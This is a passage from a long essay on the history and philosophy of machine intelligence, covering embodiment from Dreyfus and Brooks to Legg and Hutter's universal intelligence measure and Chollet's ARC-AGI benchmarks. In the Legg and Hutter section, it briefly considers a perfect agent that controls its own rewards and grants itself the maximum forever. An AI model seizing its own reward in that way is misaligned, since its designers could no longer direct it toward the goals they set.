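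The opposing view starts from the fact that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) imagine someone who has heard only one thing about Peano, an unreliable website's claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A language model picks up names from people's writing, so perhaps its words refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that she must at least intend to use the name as others do. Saul Kripke had made this point with the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so no longer uses it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, and see no clear argument that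 models can't have it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain reference without appealing to intentions. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a selection process gave it the function of doing so, which is close to Dretske's requirement. They think that some language models qualify, particularly those trained further on people's judgements of their answers. They also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so the robot reply would be wrong about what was missing. They don't claim that models understand anything. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, allows models at most a second-hand kind of reference, because people's dealings with the world shape their language, and that language shapes the numbers in the model.

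Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use studies of models' internal workings to argue that the models have some understanding. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in several languages. When they raised the pattern's activity to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore helps to produce what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and count this pattern as an example of the most basic kind. They add that such mechanisms exist alongside memorised text and crude rules of thumb, so a model might understand one question and answer the next without understanding it.

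This is good evidence against the idea that models only count which words follow which, but it does not affect Searle's premise about meaning. With enough time, the man in the room could do all of the model's arithmetic by hand, and he would see one number rise without knowing it had anything to do with a bridge. Whether the model understands depends on which account of understanding one adopts, as Chen and colleagues (2026) make clear in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

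More conversation is unlikely to settle whether models understand language. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports the philosopher O'Connor's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot show whether models really take part in our use of language. What models say about themselves is not reliable evidence either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words and, minutes later, that it lacked genuine comprehension. Action provides some further evidence, since an agent that edits a file, sees a test fail and corrects its mistake has the two-way contact with an environment that the robot reply requires, though Searle would say the error message is just another symbol.

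Researchers can also check whether a model's internal states separate the two kinds of bat, and whether changing those states changes what it then writes about them. They can compare a model before and after training on human judgements to see whether its states track facts more closely afterwards. Searle's position depends more on research into brains, because he later tied understanding to consciousness. Some work on anaesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between brain regions breaks down. If consciousness depends on that flow, a computer might have it too, but if it depends on the chemistry of nerve cells, Searle may have been right about programs.

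## Brooks's robots and the case for a body, 1972–2003

Searle argued that adding a body to a program would not make it understand. His Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a computer without a body could not even behave intelligently, except in narrow domains such as games, where somebody can state all the relevant facts in advance.

Dreyfus started from how people learn skills. A learner driver follows rules, slowly and awkwardly. With practice, the driving becomes smooth and automatic. Dreyfus thought the driver's body had by then acquired a pattern of response more flexible than the rules, and that the driver was no longer following them, even without noticing. He thought perception was a bodily skill too. In an example he took from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, people learn to feel silk by learning to move a hand in a certain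 way and to expect certain sensations.

Such skills let people cope with things they have never described. Somebody who can sign their name with a pen can also sign it with a toe in wet sand, without learning to write again. A program like Shakey's can use only the facts in its model, and Dreyfus thought nobody would ever finish writing down all the facts it needed.

He argued that skill does not consist of following explicit rules and that only something with a body can have it. He gave good reasons for the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. A machine without a body might learn unstated patterns from a very large number of examples, for instance.

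### Grey Walter's tortoises

Some machines already got by without any description of their surroundings. From 1949 the physiologist William Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises" in Bristol out of war-surplus parts and bits of old alarm clocks. Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, explains that the level of light set the speeds of a tortoise's two motors:

| Light | Drive motor | Steering motor |
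|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed |
| Moderate | Full speed | Off |
| Strong | Full speed | Half speed |

In the dark, a robot tortoise crept about in loops until its sensor detected a lamp. It then drove towards the lamp and veered off when the light became too strong. A bump on its shell closed a switch that made it back away. In front of a mirror, it approached the reflection of its own pilot light, touched the glass, retreated and approached again.

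In an unpublished manuscript of about 1961, Grey Walter used four reflexes, some of which override others, to explain how a robot tortoise gets round an obstacle to reach a light. Boden considers his analysis equivalent to the one behind Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s. Most scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys, but Brooks had read Grey Walter's book as a boy in Adelaide and built a tortoise of his own.

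### Moravec's paradox

A chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967, to the delight of the researchers he had criticised, but no robot of the time could have set up the board. The best-known description of this contrast is in *Mind Children* (1988), where Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

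Moravec knew the problem from his work on the Stanford Cart, a robot vehicle that steered by a television camera. Its computer ran for about fifteen minutes before each one-metre step, so crossing a large room took five hours. Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, had already explained why a computer that could add a million numbers in a second was so bad at steering a robot. Animals have been evolving senses and muscle control for a billion years, and their nerve circuits for these tasks have become very efficient. Deep abstract thought, which he called "little more than a parlor trick", is only a few thousand years old, and people do it so inefficiently that computers can easily beat them at it.

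He also estimated that programs on a typical computer processed images 100,000 times more slowly than an animal's visual system, and that the whole brain did ten times as much work as that system. By this estimate, a computer a million times faster would match a person. Since computers gained a factor of a thousand in speed per dollar every decade, he expected this in twenty years. His calculation mistakenly converts 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. At the rate of progress he assumed, correcting this adds only three or four years to the forecast, so the error does not explain why no such robot had appeared by 2008.

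Moravec also concluded that intelligence comes from moving about. A travelling animal keeps meeting new situations, and a wrong move can kill it. Plants and clams never became intelligent, but the octopus, a mobile relative of the clam, evolved a large brain independently of ours. This is decent evidence that mobility helped to produce intelligence in animals, but much weaker evidence about machines, because their designers can copy the results of evolution without repeating its history.

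The paradox may be less solid than its fame suggests. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has ever checked it. He considers it more a statement of what AI technologists value than of fact, according to a notice of his essay from the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Researchers seldom publish on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. That leaves mostly tasks on which the two differ, so the published record would look paradoxical even if how hard a task is for people were unrelated to how hard it is for machines. Face recognition is also a serious exception to the evolutionary explanation, because it is an ancient skill that people find effortless and computers are now extremely good at it.

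### Brooks's robot Allen, layer by layer

Brooks, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shared Moravec's belief in starting with movement. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that most researchers in the mid-1980s divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution, as Shakey's builders had. Information passes through these parts in sequence, so the robot does nothing until every part works.

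Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided robot control by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects up to reasoning about how objects behave. He planned to build a complete control system for the lowest level, debug it, never change it again, and add the next level on top. He called this the subsumption architecture. He had finished two layers and part of a third when he described his first robot, Allen. It was a cylinder about 17 inches across with a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes.

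The bottom layer keeps Allen from touching anything. It treats each echo as a push away from the obstacle, and the push weakens with the square of the distance, so a chair half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one a metre away. The program adds up the pushes, and if the total is large enough, Allen turns in the direction of the combined push and drives that way. A separate module stops the robot whenever something is directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen found an open space and stayed there until somebody came near, and two people could herd it through a doorway.

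The next layer makes Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so, it generates a random heading, adds the pushes from the obstacles, and sends the resulting direction to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. Brooks called this replacement "suppression". The bottom layer keeps running unchanged, so the module that stops the robot still works, and the bottom layer's commands reach the motors if the upper layer sends nothing.

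The third layer gives Allen a destination. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, the layer stops the wandering, looks for a clear corridor and picks a distant point in it. It then replaces the wandering layer's random headings with headings toward that point. Because Allen may have to swerve around obstacles, the third layer uses the turning of the wheels to work out how far the robot has gone, and corrects the heading. When people walked in front of Allen, it took a detour but still reached its destination.

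Sometimes a faulty echo led Allen to choose a goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then cancelled out, and Allen stood still. Standing still triggered a new search for a corridor, so Allen soon set off somewhere else, although no part of the program had diagnosed the problem. Allen spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, though Brooks admitted that the moving obstacles had deliberately moved slowly.

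### Why Brooks dropped the central world model

Brooks's main reason for avoiding stored descriptions, given in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), is that "the world is its own best model". A stored description goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chair, but the room itself is always current and contains every detail. A robot therefore needs to sense the right things often enough. Brooks also argued that no single description suits every task. A program for reaching bananas needs the locations of the boxes, while a program for checking whether the bananas are rotten needs different information.

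Another of his group's robots, Herbert, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from desks. The part that found a can drove Herbert up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm's own program began to search when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can, and the arm would draw back with it in the same way.

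Brooks called these ideas the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and moving parts. He wrote that typed input and output were "no longer of interest". His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described robots made up of independent activities that each connect directly to the world and hardly communicate with each other. Critics took the title literally. Anna Jordanous's historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's later protest that he had rejected only the representation schemes of traditional AI. The design of his robot Allen supports him, since even its bottom layer turns sonar readings into a small map of obstacles centred on the robot.

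Brooks backed the hypothesis with an evolutionary argument like Moravec's. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense well, but language and expert knowledge came quickly after that, so he inferred that they must be fairly simple. He acknowledged that progress might instead have sped up because evolution had produced symbols, in which case researchers could start with symbols and skip the rest. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his, which was true in 1990 but reflected the methods of the time.

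Allen and Herbert could only respond to what was in front of them. A robot that has to fetch milk from a closed refrigerator in another room needs an internal representation of the milk. Brooks listed getting more than a dozen behaviours to cooperate as one of his unsolved problems. Dreyfus wrote in 2007 that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to a changing context. iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, nevertheless sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners, which at first had no map of the home. In 2015 it added a map to its best model, because a cleaner that tracks where it has been misses less of the floor.

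The computer scientist Oren Etzioni accepted that AI should study complete agents in real environments but denied that the agents had to be robots. His reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed operating systems and databases as environments. They are real, they change while a program is using them, and experiments in them cost little. An agent there must still gather information and deal with the results of its commands. Etzioni's proposal has held up well, since language-model agents now do most of their work in such environments.

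### Harnad's Total Turing Test

In 1989, Stevan Harnad turned the demand for a body into a test. To pass his Total Turing Test, a machine must do everything people can do with objects and with each other, as well as with words, and its behavior must be indistinguishable from a person's. For example, it would have to discuss a shirt, find it in a heap of laundry and fold it.

Harnad argued that we judge whether other people have minds by their behaviour, since we cannot observe their minds directly. That behaviour includes far more than typing, and he saw no reason to ask less of a machine than of a person.

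Harnad's other argument is that some words must get their meaning from a direct connection to things, through an ability to pick those things out with the senses. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find each word defined by more words they didn't understand. Once some words are connected to things, others can be defined from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse" without having seen one. Harnad suspected that even a machine that could only type would need these sensory abilities to pass for a human. He had in mind a pen pal who could pass for a lifetime, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games is only slight evidence against him.

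Harnad's test is much better at showing what a machine can do than at showing that it lacks a mind. A completely paralyzed person would also fail it, and nobody concludes that such a person cannot think.

### Cog, 1993–2003

Brooks turned from insect-like robots to a humanoid in 1993, when he and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed Cog. They hypothesized that human-level intelligence needs the kind of experience an infant gets from dealing with people. Brooks traces part of this idea to Turing's 1948 report, which described a "cultural search" in which people learn largely from those around them. A humanlike body mattered because people would then treat the robot much as they treat a child, showing it things, following its gaze and correcting it.

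Cog had a head with cameras for eyes, a torso and two arms, but it never got legs. Over ten years, the MIT group taught it to turn its eyes towards moving things, follow faces and reach for objects. It could turn a crank, and it drummed with the band They Might Be Giants on television. Late in the project, Cog poked toys to learn where one object ended and another began, and which way each tended to roll. Marvin Minsky thought the researchers should have simulated Cog instead of building it, because he regarded robotics as a software problem.

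Work on Cog stopped in 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. Students had built its skills largely one at a time, and the skills never combined into anything like a child's mind. The group moved on, without a decisive experiment, to robots with narrower aims, such as Domo, which was designed to help people handle household objects. Cog's failure to develop like a child is poor evidence against the hypothesis, because children bring a powerful ability to learn to their dealings with adults, and nobody knew how to give Cog that ability.

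### Intelligence without a body

Language models are a much harder test of the view that intelligence needs a body. They learned mainly from text, the kind of input Brooks had dismissed, yet they later translated Kalamang and, in November 2026, helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the HomeBody experiment, one directed a robot around a kitchen it had never seen. The models developed abstract abilities before they had a body, the reverse of the order Brooks had recommended. Moravec also thought mobile robots were the surest route, but he allowed that the two approaches might converge, and HomeBody looks rather like that.

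The models support half of Dreyfus's argument. They succeeded where hand-written rules had failed because they learned patterns that nobody had stated, but they did so without bodies.

One answer is that the models benefit indirectly from human bodies. People wrote the text the models learn from, and it records what they learned by using their hands and eyes, including that wet soap slips and a full cup spills. This may well be true, but it gives up Brooks's claim about how to build an intelligent system, because it means that a machine can get the benefit of a body without having one. Turing's cultural search turned out to work on written culture, without a robot.

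Many robotics researchers do not accept that text has supplied enough. In *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026) call language models "fundamentally disembodied" and say the models have no grounded understanding of the physical world and often struggle to turn abstract instructions into movements. They also say the models operate purely in language, but this is out of date, and the same survey describes models that take in images, video and speech. They propose joining language models to robots rather than starting again from the body.

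Another answer is that physical skill still lags. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reported that speakers at a conference in December 2025 said humanoid robots could do backflips, but many had trouble with stairs or with picking up a glass of water. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published that September, Brooks criticized companies that hoped to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. He called this "pure fantasy thinking", because videos don't record touch, and the skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. This is a good reason to expect slow progress with buttons and shoelaces, but not to think that a machine needs such skills before it can do mathematics.

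Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, holds that language models lack a model of the physical world. In talks that year, he compared their training data with what a four-year-old has seen. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves, at roughly two million bytes a second. A large language model trains on a similar amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. Children born blind receive far less data and grow up just as intelligent, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

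LeCun's remedy is almost the opposite of Brooks's. He wants machines to learn an internal model that predicts what will happen next, rather than have one written by hand, and he does not think they must learn it by acting. In 2025 his group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots, and used it to move objects with robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data.

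Physical AI has since become a field, with "Physical AGI" as its ultimate aim. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) defines it as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback, and distinguishes it from "digital AI". Someone who uses the term "Physical AGI" can accept that a machine without a body is intelligent and still say that it lacks a large part of what people can do, which is a much weaker claim than Dreyfus and Brooks made.

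Brooks said in 1990 that evidence would decide whether his hypothesis was right, but he did not say what evidence would count against it. If the hypothesis means that no machine can reason well without its own sensors and limbs, language models have refuted it. His narrower claim about hands would be wrong if a robot learned to button a shirt from video alone, without touch data. LeCun would be wrong if a model trained only on text could reliably plan actions in physical situations unlike any that people have written about.

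People who think a body is unnecessary should also be able to say what would change their minds. Researchers could train two models the same way on the same amount of data, with part of one model's data coming from controlling a robot. If that model did clearly better at law or mathematics, it would show that a body helps with more than physical tasks.

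## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, 2007

Etzioni had argued that an agent could work in an operating system as well as in a robot, and textbooks soon took a similar view. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) around the agent, which they defined as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through "effectors". An effector could be a hand, a motor or a command in a program. They described AI as the study of rational agents, which take the actions they can expect to be most successful, given what they have perceived and already know. The book treated logic, planning and vision as ways for an agent to choose its next action. A 1998 textbook by David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel also defined intelligence in terms of agents, which had to learn from experience and adjust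 to changing goals.

These definitions provided no scale for comparing a chess program with a dog or a person. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed one in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, had worked out a mathematical theory of a perfect agent. They looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common, concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this as an equation.

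### The equation

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the chance of one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and two heads are a quarter each, so the best plan is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices and changes its guess will earn more than one that doesn't.

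Legg and Hutter used rewards because they could not assume that every machine understands instructions. People train dogs in the same way.

The equation is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far |
| μ (mu) | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
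| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | Add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
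| Υ (upsilon) | The agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Somebody who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. Legg and Hutter gave a polynomial that also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 but continues with 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. They inferred that preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, and that agents that do so should on average score higher on a measure of intelligence.

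The weights have a large effect. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, and two agents that each did well in one of them:

| | Simple environment | Complex environment | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 3 bits | 10 bits | |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/1024 | |
| Agent A's reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1126 |
| Agent B's reward | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0134 |

By this measure, agent A is more than eight times as intelligent as agent B, although their rewards are simply swapped between the two environments. The simple environment has 128 times the weight of the complex one, so it determines the ranking. Even a perfect result in the complex environment would add only about 0.0001 to B's total. The full sum includes far more complex environments than simple ones, and together they can matter, but each contributes little.

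Deep Blue therefore scores very low, since it can only play chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. In another of their examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down on the next turn for eight times the reward of resting. The crude learner mostly rests because it considers only the next reward. An agent that looks two turns ahead climbs, and would generally rank higher.

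AIXI, Hutter's perfect agent, has the highest possible score. It would be a superintelligence if anyone could build it, but no computer could run it. AIXI considers every environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. Nobody knows how humans would score, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether they would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

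### An action is only a symbol

In this framework, every intelligent system is an agent by definition. Legg and Hutter allowed that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without pursuing any goal, but said that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. A mathematician who proved theorems in her head and never told anyone would not score any higher for proving them.

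But an action is only one symbol from a finite list, such as "left" or "right", that the agent sends to the environment, so moving an arm and typing a word are the same kind of action. Turing had separated machines that handle information from machines that do physical work, and by his distinction the agent only handles information. Any motors or fingers it controls are part of the environment. In the HomeBody experiment, for instance, Astra's action was to call a skill such as "pick", and whether the fingers then closed on the milk carton depended on the environment.

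This lets Legg and Hutter put a robot, a chatbot and a dog on one scale, but it leaves out how long an agent takes to decide. The equation describes an agent only by the actions it picks, so it would give Astra the same score as an agent that made the same choices instantly. Decision time matters for a running robot, as Astra's slow steering of the simulated humanoid showed. Legg and Hutter wrote that taking turns is not a serious restriction, which is true of chess without a clock.

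Legg and Hutter also answered Searle by arguing that understanding is irrelevant to their purpose if it makes no measurable difference to what a machine achieves, and that the score already includes it if it does. They accepted that a gigantic table of ready-made answers could count as intelligent if it worked in enough environments.

### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no computer program can work out K for every environment. Finding K requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, but some shorter programs may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although in practice they can check only for some regularities. Similarly, a tester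 could try an agent in a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure that also counts running time.

José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test on such a measure, using letter sequences like those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. His test shows that the approach can work, but it requires only prediction, not action. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, extended the idea to agents that act, though they warned that building a practical test from the definition was not straightforward.

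A more damaging objection is that K depends on the "reference machine", the computer the programs are written for. An environment that takes three bits to describe on one machine may take ten on another. If a different machine swapped the two complexities in the example above, agent B would win by the same margin. Legg and Hutter answered that any such machine can imitate any other with a program of fixed length, which limits how far the complexities can shift. They expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but admitted that they had no elegant solution. Even with this limit, the weights can change greatly, since a shift of only seven bits changes a weight by a factor of 128. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that a badly chosen machine can make even AIXI behave terribly, and concluded that the intelligence score is entirely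 subjective.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simple environments so much weight. A hospital is far more complex than noughts and crosses, so an agent's ability to run a hospital would barely affect its score. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and many complex ones. That is true, but it does not help an employer choose between two mediocre agents.

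Finally, an agent's goals come from outside, as reward. Whoever designs the environment decides what to reward, and an agent that developed aims of its own, as Samantha does in *Her*, would get no reward for pursuing them. Legg and Hutter pointed out that this is still flexible, because a designer can reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. They conceded that people's rewards and punishments, such as pain, arise inside them, and that a separate goal system would make the model more accurate. But they did not want to give the agent control of its own rewards, because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum forever, which they compared to taking drugs.

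### Chollet's alternative: efficiency in learning

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the system already knew and how much practice it had. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after three rounds and the other after three thousand, the quicker learner is more intelligent by this definition.

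Legg and Hutter had chosen not to include the efficient use of computing resources in their definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their measure does favour agents that learn quickly within an environment, but Chollet also counts what happened before the test began. Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can do only one thing, while Chollet faults it because its engineers did most of the learning.

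Chollet's definition is hard to apply to language models, because nobody can list everything in their training data that might help with a given task. He therefore designed puzzles on which prior knowledge should help little. Each puzzle in his collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The winning program in a 2020 contest used brute-force search to solve about 20 per cent of the private puzzles.

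In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run contests and develop further versions. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires several steps of reasoning and takes people about five minutes per puzzle, up from thirty seconds in the first version. Both versions are now nearly solved. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, released by OpenAI in November 2026, at 98.5 per cent on the first and 95.8 per cent on the second. In the foundation's annual contest, the best private score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026.

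Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material.

### ARC-AGI-3

Of current tests, the foundation's next one is closest to what Legg and Hutter had in mind, because it puts an agent into many environments that it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. There is no reward after each move, and the player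 sees only that a level has ended. The game waits as long as the player takes to choose each move.

To make earlier learning less useful, the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only that players have a basic grasp of objects, shapes and simple physics, and can recognise that some things pursue goals. They also tested the games with random players, and rejected any level that such a player could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

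Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten independently finished every level at their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

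The score compares how many moves a machine makes on each level with how many a middling player made among the people who completed it. If that player needed 10 moves and the machine needs 100, the ratio is one tenth, and the foundation squares it, so the machine gets 1 per cent. Trying everything until something works therefore earns almost nothing. All the games count equally, but within a game the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. Legg and Hutter would have given the simplest environments the most weight.

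### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

At ARC-AGI-3's launch in March 2026, the four leading models tested scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. Their successors did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's model and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around it.

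ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. A person in the standard setup would forget everything after each move except what was in their notebook. The gap is large for other models too, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

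| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 per cent in any setup, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher in the standard setup, at about 80 per cent.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the results of letting the model retain its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize answered that only a common setup allows fair comparisons between companies.

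Both are right, because the standard setup is better for ranking models against each other, while the adapted one is fairer for comparing a model with people, since the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking. The adapted setup also contains no hints about the games, unlike the one that researchers at Duke University wrote with a few of the public games in mind. The Duke setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

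The harness, which is the software around a model, accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores. But a similar change only tripled the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the improvement since July must come from the model. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore overstated.

Astra also learned the games with less trial and error than people did. At its highest reasoning setting in the adapted setup, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on each game in a compact notation of its own, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured parts. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it acknowledged that Astra had surpassed the human baseline.

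The comparison is less favourable to the machine under Chollet's full definition. The score counts only moves, so it ignores how long a machine computes and how much training it had. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation had paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Outsiders also cannot tell how many similar games a model practised on before the test.

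ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It repeated this in September, when OpenAI was citing Astra's result to support its claim to have reached AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A home is much less orderly, and Astra had trouble keeping track of even a simulated one. A player of ARC-AGI-3 also only has to discover rules that somebody else has written. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

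## The coffee test, 2009

The coffee test puts a machine in a stranger's home, where it has to talk to the owner and use its own hands. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, every player has the same few keys, and the game advances only when the player makes a move.

The idea came from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. In July 2007 he told the magazine PC World that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, according to *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He later seems to have become more open to the idea. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his house, and that he thought this was a good goal for a fifteen-year-old.

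### Hall's protocol

J. Storrs Hall turned the remark into a test in October 2009, at a workshop at the University of Tennessee. Ben Goertzel and the engineer Itamar Arel had organised the workshop to draw up a "roadmap" for AGI, with agreed ways of measuring progress. Hall described it in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, published by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded program could. Turing's test was the classic candidate, but critics thought it was too hard and measured the wrong thing, the ability to fool a judge.

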